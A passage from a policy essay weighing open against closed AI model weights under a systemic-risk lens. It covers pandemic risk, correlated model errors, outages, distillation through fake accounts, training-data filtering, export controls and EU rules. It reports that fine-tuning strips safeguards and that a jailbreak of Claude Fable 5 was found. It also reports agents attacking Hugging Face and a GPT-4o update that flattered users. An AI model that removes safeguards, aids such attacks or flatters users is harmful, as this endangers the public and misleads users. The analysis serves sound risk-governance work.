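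Software defences can therefore probably keep up with old weights where updates are automatic, but will fall behind elsewhere. The damage can be severe without being permanent. After the NotPetya attack, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days. An attack that disabled the power grid for months could do far more harm, because people would die before engineers restored it, though the country would usually still be able to rebuild.

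The world's eight billion immune systems can't be updated remotely, as software can. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines backed by large trials that December. In 2021 the G7 governments adopted a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days. If infections doubled every five days, one case would grow to about a million in that time, unless people slowed the spread in other ways.

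Knowledge about biology also goes out of date more slowly than knowledge about software flaws. A flaw in this year's browser will probably be gone in five years, but a virus that can infect people now will probably still be able to infect most people in twenty years, unless they have caught it or been vaccinated. If laboratory equipment and DNA become cheaper in the meantime, the same model weights will be more useful to an attacker. The best reason for less concern is that the novices had difficulty with the laboratory work, which improvements in written advice may not remove.

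Some biological defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Clean indoor air, stocks of good masks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would work against attackers using old or new models. These defences take years to build, so people have to start before they know whether *h* is large. They would be useful against natural epidemics even if *h* turned out to be zero.

A pathogen made with a model's help could therefore satisfy the third link, harm that propagates, even if the number of copies of the model stayed the same. But humanity recovered from COVID-19 and from much deadlier epidemics before it, so a single outbreak would have to be far worse than those to cause global ruin. Several outbreaks at once might cause it. They are more likely than if each attacker's chance of success were independent, because every attempt depends on whether the model can really help start a pandemic,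 and if it could help one attacker, it could help the others too.

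## Whether keeping weights closed avoids the systemic case

If a developer keeps its weights on its own servers, the first two steps of the ecological argument fail, because the model can't spread beyond the developer's ability to withdraw it. But closed weights don't prevent the other route to systemic risk in the 2014 paper, which is ubiquity. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and a fault in its model can reach all of them even if no copy leaves OpenAI's servers.

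Suppose ten hospitals each use a different model, and each model has an independent 1% chance per year of developing a serious fault. The chance that all ten hospitals have trouble in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. If they share one model, it is 1 in 100. Sharing a model therefore makes simultaneous failure much more likely, but the average number of hospitals in trouble is 0.1 a year either way, and customers mostly compare averages when they choose a supplier.

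### Bad updates and shared outages

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which then had around 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt something was off, but that the results of its quantitative tests and a trial on a small share of users had looked good. It began withdrawing the update within days, and could distribute the correction to all users as easily as it had distributed the update.

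On the morning of 3 September 2026, the rival services ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed its infrastructure, and SpaceXAI reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre that took some Grok services down for about three and a half hours. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* adds that the coding tool Cursor also failed, even though it is built on several companies' models, and that it blamed Claude and Grok.

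No company has confirmed a common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or came from a shared dependency not visible to outsiders. IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?* cites a monitoring service that counted 45 OpenAI incidents in 90 days, with a median length of just under two hours. If three companies each had 180 two-hour incidents a year, independently of one another, all three would have incidents at the same time about 0.9 times a year. But the service classed only one of the 45 incidents as major. If each company instead had four independent major outages a year, lasting three hours each, all three would be down at the same time about once in 44,000 years.

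The September outages were large, so pure coincidence seems unlikely. A link between the Claude and Grok outages is at least plausible, since SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" and Anthropic has a deal to use SpaceX's computing capacity. If those two outages shared a cause, only two independent events had to coincide, which on the same assumptions would happen about once in 90 years.

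Failures can also pass between companies that share no hardware. Suppose three services of equal size each run at 70% of capacity. If one fails and all its users switch, the other two each have to carry 105% of capacity. Power grids can collapse in a similar way, and Taleb and colleagues cite cascading blackouts as an example of systemic harm. It isn't known whether anything like this happened on 3 September.

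All three services were back the same day, which is far from ruin. An outage could approach ruin only if people depended on a model for something vital and had lost every other way of doing it. Anyone running an open model on their own machines that morning could have kept working.

### Rivals that make the same mistakes

A shared error can go unnoticed for much longer than an outage, because people who check an answer with another copy of the same model will often get the same answer.

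*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how much ten copies of one model know between them. Researchers gave the copies 50 forecasting questions and recorded which ones each copy got wrong. The errors of copies of the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68. If ρ is the correlation between errors, N equally good forecasters are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

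independent ones. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 forecasters. More copies would hardly help, since the value can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.5, even with a million of them. When ten copies traded in a simulated prediction market, the market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone, a difference within the margin of error.

The models in these tests included versions of Mistral, GLM-4 and Llama, which are families with published weights. Correlated error comes from many users relying on the same model, regardless of who holds the weights. Open weights at least let users modify the model, but modified versions keep many of the base model's defects, as described earlier.

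Buying from several closed suppliers may help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between the errors of each pair of models was between 0.74 and 0.82. The researchers suggest three causes: overlapping training data from the public internet, similar training on human feedback, and similar architecture.

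That correlation probably overstates how many faults the models share. The researchers defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. Three forecasters who gave every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, although none had made a mistake. The researchers also saw signs that some of the answers were in the models' training data. For the same reasons, the figures don't show that rival models are more alike than copies of a single model. They are still evidence that using three suppliers provides fewer than three independent opinions.

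### What the host can still do

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that developers who publish weights can no longer detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, control who has access, or withdraw the model. The value of these powers depends on whether the developer can use them before the harm is done.

Closed weights help a great deal against harm that accumulates while the service runs. Suppose a service has a billion conversations a day, and a fault produces dangerous medical advice in one in a million of them, or 1,000 a day. A host that repairs the fault after four days has allowed 4,000 such conversations, and one that takes a month has allowed 30,000, but either way the advice stops when the model changes.

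Being able to withdraw a closed model helps less when the harm happens all at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Central control let the company distribute the fault that quickly, but withdrawing the update didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Similarly, if a faulty model update caused AI agents to delete people's files, the host could restore the previous model in minutes, but that wouldn't bring back the files. Closing a customer's account also doesn't stop a worm or virus that the customer has already released.

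Account bans work only if banned users can't easily return. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers who give customers access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. As with file copies in the earlier model of births and deaths, bans reduce the number of accounts only if Anthropic removes them faster than resellers open new ones.

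Monitoring can also fail. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 spent a weekend in its systems, even though they ran on models that OpenAI could have shut down at any moment. Shutting down a model is the surest remedy a host has, but it cuts off every user to stop a fault that harms only some. The more hospitals and power companies rely on a model, the harder it is for its owner to shut it down.

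### How closed capability gets out

The LLaMA and miqu leaks described earlier apparently began with copies that Meta and Mistral had given to outsiders. This is a problem for tiered release. If a developer gives weights to 100 vetted organisations, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. A government that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, so only one new party would hold the model, but the developer might never learn of the theft and so might not warn anyone.

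Developers can distil a model from its answers, without access to its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic, which doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, accused three Chinese developers of using false accounts to train their own models on Claude's output. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three used about 24,000 accounts in total, according to Anthropic, which averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so few accounts may have looked unusual by volume alone. Anthropic says it noticed patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and matched some of the metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

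In some requests, DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such explanations are good training material for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These are one company's allegations against its competitors, and its post describes the metadata without publishing any. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the allegations in Fortune, places them in a years-old global debate about where fraud ends and standard practice begins. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate method, but objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms. Someone defending the accused companies could answer that Claude also learned from other people's writing, much of it used without their permission. That matters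 for deciding who is in the right, but it doesn't change how easily others can copy a closed model's capabilities.

Nobody outside these companies knows how much the copying helped. Anthropic claims that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* more simply credits that model to Z.ai being very good at its work and having built this line of models since 2021. Z.ai was not among the three companies Anthropic named. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai announced that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a base model to reason and use tools. Answers from a stronger model would be especially useful at that stage, so the announcement is consistent with either copying or Z.ai's own skill.

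GLM-5.3 is also the best evidence that imitation doesn't fully explain how open models catch up with closed ones. It nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview in some of Anthropic's hacking tests about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Only selected defenders had been able to use Mythos, so Z.ai probably had few chances to question it, though it could still have learned from weaker models that were on sale.

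### How far behind the open models are

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the lag with an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May 2026, they took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025. It rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher than the older model's. The estimate covers only models with enough public test results, so the real gap is larger whenever a closed laboratory has a stronger model it has not released.

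AISI's July estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag between open and closed models concerns hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In the network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model even when it was released, so DeepSeek's lag there must have been more than seven months. AISI had earlier measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

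CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, found similar lags. In May it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models from the previous December in general ability and from February in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure for GLM-5.3.

| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
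|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Best available | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

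Public benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It concedes that some private testers may have used hosts that ran the open models badly. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and also found it significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test that CAISI had built. The two models had similar results in hacking.

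### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders who can use the closed models to prepare. Suppose defenders start work when a dangerous closed model appears, and an equally capable open model follows some months later. The open model endangers people only until the defences are ready, so the share of the danger that a fixed head start removes varies widely with how long the defences take to build.

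| Time the defences need | Danger avoided with 4 months' lead | Danger avoided with 7 months' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 67% | 100% |
| 1 year | 33% | 58% |
| 3 years | 11% | 19% |
| 10 years | 3% | 6% |

Keeping a model closed for a few months may provide most of the protection needed for software that updates itself, but it provides hardly any when the defense is clean indoor air in public buildings. Even a browser that updates itself stays vulnerable until each fix arrives. In the October work listed by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each.

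Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post that is neutral on open release, also relies on warning time. It predicts that the first AI-assisted attacks will be small, and that governments will then panic and ban open models well before anyone can kill on a huge scale. The post's own caveat is that bioterrorism may be too rare, and AI progress too fast, for a small attack to come first. A ban also wouldn't remove weights that are already published, so it would work only if no model in circulation at the time of the first attack could assist the later, larger ones. A government that reacts late can still have closed models switched off.

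How long an open developer can delay the release of an ability by withholding its own model depends on how soon another developer would publish an equally good one, not on the lag between open and closed models. That may take less than four months, since the lead among open models changed hands at least twice between June and August 2026. Suppose five developers would each publish a model of a given ability after a random wait that averages ten months. The first model will appear after two months on average. If one developer abstains, the average rises to two and a half months, a delay of about two weeks. If four abstain, the average is ten months, and if all five do, the model never appears.

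Each developer can therefore truthfully argue that holding back alone would make almost no difference, even though it would make an enormous difference if they all did it. The lag was measured while several companies were publishing weights, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if the leading ones all stopped. The remaining developers would probably be slower. If closed laboratories also stopped offering their newest models to the public, imitators would have nothing new to distil. Smaller users couldn't easily take over because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, they can use a downloaded model but lack the computing power to build its successor.

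### Who controls the switch

A host that can correct and withdraw a model also has power over the people who use it. It decides who may use the model, for what purposes and at what price, and can change those terms at any time. If much of the world's work comes to depend on AI, a few companies would have that power over most of the economy. Astral Codex Ten compares the choice between open and closed weights to a choice between being free yeomen and being corporate serfs, because open weights are the only AI that users can own.

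The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* replies that openness is not the same as freedom. Meta publishes Llama 4, but it withholds the training data and can refuse to license the model to companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The essay argues that liberty in AI should rest on a legal framework that balances innovation with safety. Governments have restrained railways, banks and telephone companies with competition law, price rules and duties to serve every customer, without giving every citizen infrastructure of their own.

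This reply is strongest where courts are independent and the danger comes from companies. It is weak if the government itself abuses the power or acts more slowly than the technology develops. Astral Codex Ten accepts that people could stay free without open weights, but expects the ways of doing so to be "fewer and harder".

The lag also weakens the case for openness. An open model guarantees people a tool several months behind the best, but it doesn't give them data centres. That is enough to keep a small firm in business when its supplier cuts it off, but it may do little against a company or an army that has the newest model and millions of chips to run it on. If such a group used AI to seize power permanently, the society it ruled would suffer a loss it couldn't recover from, even if no model had spread. Closed control can therefore also lead to ruin, although Taleb and colleagues don't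 discuss this.

### One exposure or two

Keeping weights closed doesn't seem to avoid systemic risk. Open and closed models both depend on a few base models trained on much the same data, so hidden faults can be widespread either way. Closed and open release also seem to be two stages of the same exposure, since open models have recently matched closed ones within about six to nine months. The choice matters most for what people can do after something goes wrong. A host can withdraw a bad update within days, but nobody can recall weights already copied to a million disks. However, people who run their own copies don't have to worry about an outage at a host's data center.

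Whether closed weights are safer depends on the harm. For an ability that could help start a pandemic, keeping weights closed is clearly the better choice, even if it delays access by only months, because a host can watch for such requests and refuse them but can't do so on copies others have downloaded. For everyday faults and outages, many independently run copies offer some protection. A rule that treated only open release as systemic would miss both the dependence on a few hosts and the training of the next closed model. Recent experience suggests that anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities within a year.

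## Barriers before release and control afterwards

Natural barriers contain most shocks in nature. Taleb and colleagues point out that even large forest fires stay small on a global scale because oceans, deserts, mountains and differences in climate stop them from spreading further. For engineered crops, they would accept either barriers that stop the genes from spreading or, where no barrier is possible, adequate evaluation before release. But they also argue that in some complex systems controlled experiments can't reveal every systemic consequence, which makes adequate evaluation hard to achieve.

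A barrier can either stop a crop or model from spreading or make it harmless if it does spread. Plant breeders and AI developers have tried both approaches.

### Distance and sterile seed

The oldest barrier is distance. American growers of certified maize seed keep their fields about 200 metres from other maize, and in 2003 federal regulators required one mile for maize engineered to produce drugs.

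How well distance prevents cross-pollination depends on how quickly the pollen thins out. Suppose that pollen from an engineered field fertilises 1% of the seeds on plants 10 metres away. If that share halves with every further 10 metres, it is about 2 in 100 million at 200 metres. If it falls with the square of the distance instead, it is 25 in a million at 200 metres and about 4 in 10 million at a mile. In that case, a neighbouring field with ten million seeds would contain about 250 hybrids at 200 metres and four at a mile. The bentgrass pollen that travelled 13 miles in Oregon suggests that the second pattern is sometimes closer to the truth. Distance also doesn't help if people move the seed in trucks or mislabelled bags.

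In March 1998 the seed company Delta and Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture patented a way to make a crop's seed sterile. The plants carry a gene for a toxin that kills an embryo late in its development, but an extra stretch of DNA keeps the gene switched off. Before selling the seed, the company treats it with a chemical that makes the plant produce an enzyme, which cuts out the extra stretch. The farmer's crop grows normally because its embryos have already passed the stage at which the toxin acts, but the seeds it produces don't germinate.

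No company has sold such a crop. Campaigners named the technique "Terminator" and argued that it would force poor farmers, many of whom replant their own seed, to buy new seed every year. Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised in 1999 not to commercialise it. In 2000 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments not approve field trials for the time being. The inventors mainly wanted to stop farmers replanting seed without paying, and containment was a secondary benefit. The technique was the best barrier against gene flow that anyone had designed, but it stayed off the market for reasons that had little to do with containment.

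The sterility treatment would not have been a perfect barrier. If it failed in one seed in 1,000, a million spilled seeds would include a thousand fertile ones, and the whole next generation would descend from them. A safeguard in an open model has the same weakness if the people who most want to copy the model want it without the safeguard.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A developer can avoid that problem by publishing a model that never learned the dangerous material. This is more like leaving a gene out of a plant than making its seed sterile. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained some models on all the text and others on a version with documents related to biological threats filtered out.

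The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, and let through about 92% of the main training data without further checks. The strong version of the filter discarded every flagged document. The weak version did the same for the main data, but in the last phase of training it passed flagged documents to a small language model and kept those the model classified as harmless. This cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5%. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors and used less than 1% of the computing power that training required.

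The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about the sensitive topics and about as well on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards.

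That is a lot of fine-tuning, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the text the models saw in their original training. The experiment shows that the filtered knowledge takes a lot of fine-tuning to restore, but it can't show what an attacker with far more resources could do. The models also used the missing information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The test questions covered harmless knowledge that goes along with dangerous knowledge, so the results measure dangerous ability only indirectly. The models were also small, and the researchers stopped training when the unfiltered one reached 50% on a four-way multiple-choice test, where guessing scores 25%.

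The effectiveness of filtering training data could depend a good deal on the model's size. Suppose the data contain 10,000 documents that teach a dangerous skill, and a filter catches 99% of them. A small model may learn little from the remaining 100, but a larger one that learns more from each document may be able to learn the skill from those alone. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. They also ask whether a dangerous ability could emerge from individually harmless data, which no filter of this kind would prevent.

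Later tests have given mixed results. Casper and colleagues report that a second group also used filtering to reduce models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but that OpenAI's researchers found one version of the method ineffective for gpt-oss. The results are hard to compare because developers rarely publish how much they filtered. The effects of filtering seem to last best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well when it targets narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as rudeness.

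Hacking may be the hardest case for filtering training data, because a model trained without material on software flaws can't help either attackers or defenders find them. Such filtering would have made GLM-5.2 useless to Hugging Face in July. Filtering looks more promising in biology, since most users don't need detailed virology, although vaccine researchers do.

Filtering training data has one clear advantage over other safeguards. If the base model never had a dangerous skill, a criminal can't recover the skill by going back to the base model, and every model derived from it lacks the skill unless somebody teaches it. But one developer's filtering protects the public only if no other developer has published an equally capable model without it.

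### Safeguards meant to outlast fine-tuning

Most developers add safeguards after the model has learned the dangerous material. Researchers have tried to make a model keep refusing, or stay incompetent at a dangerous task, even after other people train it further. One method, called circuit breaking, aims to scramble the model's internal processing of harmful material while leaving its other abilities intact.

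O'Brien and colleagues report that others could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often within a few dozen. Steps differ in size between experiments, so this is only a rough comparison with the 10,000 steps for filtering. They found that circuit breaking complemented filtering by giving some protection when the dangerous information was in the prompt, but no combination they tested withstood every attack. Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make this burdensome.

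If removing a safeguard cost $100,000, most petty criminals would not bother, but only one person would need to pay, because they could then publish the result for everyone else. A safeguard that deters 99.9% of people from removing it themselves may therefore delay the first unsafe derivative without doing much to limit its spread.

### Testing the worst version before release

Developers who can't prevent dangerous derivatives can try to make one themselves before release. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. They trained one version, which had a web browser, to be as capable as possible at biology tasks that could contribute to a threat, and another to do well in hacking contests. Both did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of danger in both fields. The biology version was perhaps slightly more capable than other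 open models. After these tests, OpenAI published the weights of the original gpt-oss.

This is the right kind of test for a family of models, because a criminal can choose the most useful member. Like any test at release, though, it needs a margin for techniques that people discover later. Suppose a model's most dangerous version scores 95% of the level at which developers would withhold it, and new techniques raise the score by 10% a year. It would reach that level in about six months, compared with nearly four years if it had started at 70%.

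Tse and colleagues similarly recommend in their framework that a developer planning an open release set its warning levels lower than the developer of a closed model, because a closed model's host can still restrict access and monitor use. They add that nobody has yet worked out risk thresholds specific to open weights. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, tested GLM-5.3 before releasing it, but Anthropic's researchers could still remove most of its refusals.

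The framework covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control and systemic risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes those worse than closed release does. It counts the failure of many applications built on one flawed base model as an accident, although it describes such failures as "correlated and cascading", which is close to what Taleb and colleagues mean by systemic. The omission is reasonable given the evidence so far, but it would be unacceptable under the 2014 rule, which puts the burden of proof on the developer when evidence is missing.

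No pre-release test comes close to the certainty the rule requires. Even a test of the worst version measures only a model's abilities and shows little about how far the resulting harm would spread. Such a test can more easily justify withholding a model than releasing it.

### Releasing in stages

Developers can also widen access gradually. Bengio and colleagues describe a spectrum that runs from models nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, data and code are all freely available. Open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 fall in the middle. A developer can move along the spectrum one step at a time, watch for unexpected uses, and change its plans or safeguards before the last step. The earlier arguments for tiered access and for delaying release depend on such steps.

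If people can only send prompts to a model, the developer sees how they use it but learns little about how they would modify it. If they can also fine-tune it on the developer's servers, the developer can see the modified versions and still delete them. Hosted fine-tuning is therefore a useful way to learn how people might modify a model before releasing its weights, though people with bad intentions may wait for that release.

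Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal incentive for open release. Leading American laboratories want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed independent risk evaluations. The paper argues that some models are strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish, but admits that this range may be narrow. If no model met both conditions, the schedule would push developers to publish an unsafe model or break the agreement, so much would depend on whether the evaluators could block a release.

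Staged release delays the irreversible step of publishing the weights but does not remove it. Once the weights are public, control passes to whoever runs the platforms where people find, store and use them.

### Which copies anyone can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". The same is probably true of other controls. The breakdown below is reconstructed from how people obtain and run models.

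| Point of control | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Published models and their public derivatives | Private copies, other sites, peer-to-peer sharing |
| Cloud providers | Models that people run on rented machines | Models on people's own machines |
| Makers and sellers of large AI chips | The largest models, and the training of new ones | Small or compressed models, chips already sold |
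| Export law | Unpublished weights, hosted access, chip sales | Published weights, developers beyond its jurisdiction |

Hosting sites can do more than delete a page. They can remove a model from search results, require users to identify themselves, and compare new uploads with banned weights to catch renamed copies. In the earlier model of births and deaths, these measures mostly reduce *b*, the rate at which people make new copies. If a site can block a share *f* of all new copying, the population shrinks when

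*f* > 1 − *d*/*b*.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how many people to vaccinate. A site would have to block about 9% of the copying if a model gained 11 new copies for every 10 that disappeared, half if it gained two for each one lost, and 99% if it gained 100 for each one lost. Popular models probably have ratios close to the last one, since a stored file costs almost nothing to keep. Blocking works less well than the formula implies if users go elsewhere, as they did after Civitai's ban.

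People get these models from fairly few places, though. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) points out that weights are useful only with registries, compatible file formats, conversion scripts and programs to run them. Running models locally makes people less dependent on the big cloud companies, but control over which models they can find, and which work by default, is becoming more concentrated.

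On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia already makes most of the chips that run large models, so one company would have influence over two rows of the table. It has a commercial reason not to use that influence, because each additional copy of a model that someone runs may lead to more chip sales. It also signed the industry's July open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which opposed broad restrictions. But Nvidia needs the US government's permission to export its chips, which could make Hugging Face more responsive to the government than it was before. Neither effect has been visible yet.

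According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, nobody is currently responsible for harm that comes from hosting open models. The commentary proposes that Congress extend software liability to the distribution of models. It leaves open whether a site like Hugging Face should have to make basic checks on the models it serves, as app stores and cloud companies do to varying degrees with other software. It would be practical to require such a site to check files for hidden malicious code, but not to know what each of two million models could help someone do. If the site faced unlimited liability, it might delete most of them.

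*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) suggests a lighter method. Developers would publish a separate safety card with each model, and a revised Apache licence would explicitly cover fine-tunes, adaptations and merges. Anyone who distributed a model trained using another model or its outputs would have to begin the new model's name with the original's, which would make even distilled models traceable. But about 15% of recorded derivatives already have a different licence from their parent model, and people with something to hide are the least likely to keep the original name.

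Some cloud companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, offer open models as a ready-made service, so they know which model answers each request and can screen the requests. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies that provide access are often the best placed to act. They handle a lot of traffic. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, citing the news agency Xinhua, reports that open models processed 54% of the text on one American gateway, Vercel, on 25 August. A company that only rents out machines knows less, because its staff see a customer's model as a large private file.

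None of this affects a person who runs the model at home. Whether someone can do that depends on the model's size. At four bits per weight, the 320 billion weights of GLM-5.3 take up 160 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of two typical data-centre processors and leave no room for the computation. Tse and colleagues therefore think that the danger of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This barrier weakens with time. If the price of such hardware halves every two years, a machine that costs $80,000 now will cost $10,000 in six years, and the weights will work as well as they do today. Compressing the model or distilling it into a smaller one shortens the wait further.

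Chip controls mainly slow the development of new base models, because training takes far more computing power than running a finished model, and few groups can do it unnoticed. In the crop model's terms, the controls reduce the inflow from the field but do little about the copies already in circulation.

### A switch that reached only hosted models

Export law treats hosted and published models very differently, as an episode in June 2026 showed. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), an Amazon researcher found a way round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 that might help attackers, and Amazon's chief executive told the government. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users'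 nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by midnight.

On 26 June the department allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on both models four days later. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* adds that Fable returned with extra safeguards on 1 July, but Mythos stayed restricted to approved American institutions. The government never published the order.

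The switch was fast but crude. It cut off hospitals and programmers along with hackers, and Anthropic said that the same trick worked on models that had been on sale for months. President Macron of France warned that such power would hurt both the economies that depend on American AI and the companies that sell it. In the same month, however, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets almost anyone use it. If somebody had found a comparable problem in that model, a letter from the American or Chinese government could not have switched off the copies.

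Export rules have not restricted open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, the first to control model weights themselves, excluded any model whose developer had published its weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights, and that China's support for open models exploits this gap.

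That is slightly too strong if Khawam is right about chokepoints, since the government can still restrict chips, sanction a developer, or forbid American companies to deal with it. But these measures act on companies. R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where something physical passes through a place officials can watch, and Just Security adds that controls on open models would do little about misuse at home. Such controls would also require developers to verify each user's identity, so the models would no longer be open.

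### What European law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules for open models. Its AI Act defines systemic risk partly as risk that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", which is closer to the 2014 meaning than most legal language is. The law presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

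Developers of smaller open models are exempt from most of the paperwork if they use a genuinely free licence and publish the weights and basic information about the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their developers have to notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

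The Act doesn't forbid anyone to publish the weights of such a model, but it lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. This power is effective for a hosted model, but the developer of an open model can comply only by taking down its own pages.

People who modify a model can also acquire duties. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, anyone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the legal provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the original posed systemic risk, in which case all the duties apply.

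Very few derivatives come near that threshold. A common estimate of training effort is six operations per weight per token. At that rate, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 300 million tokens, the most that O'Brien and colleagues used, would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. If the original model took 10²⁵, the threshold would be about 26,000 times higher. The Commission's rule sensibly spares thousands of hobbyists and small firms, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the danger. Someone who removes a model's safeguards takes on no provider duties under this rule, although they may break other laws.

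### What American law leaves open

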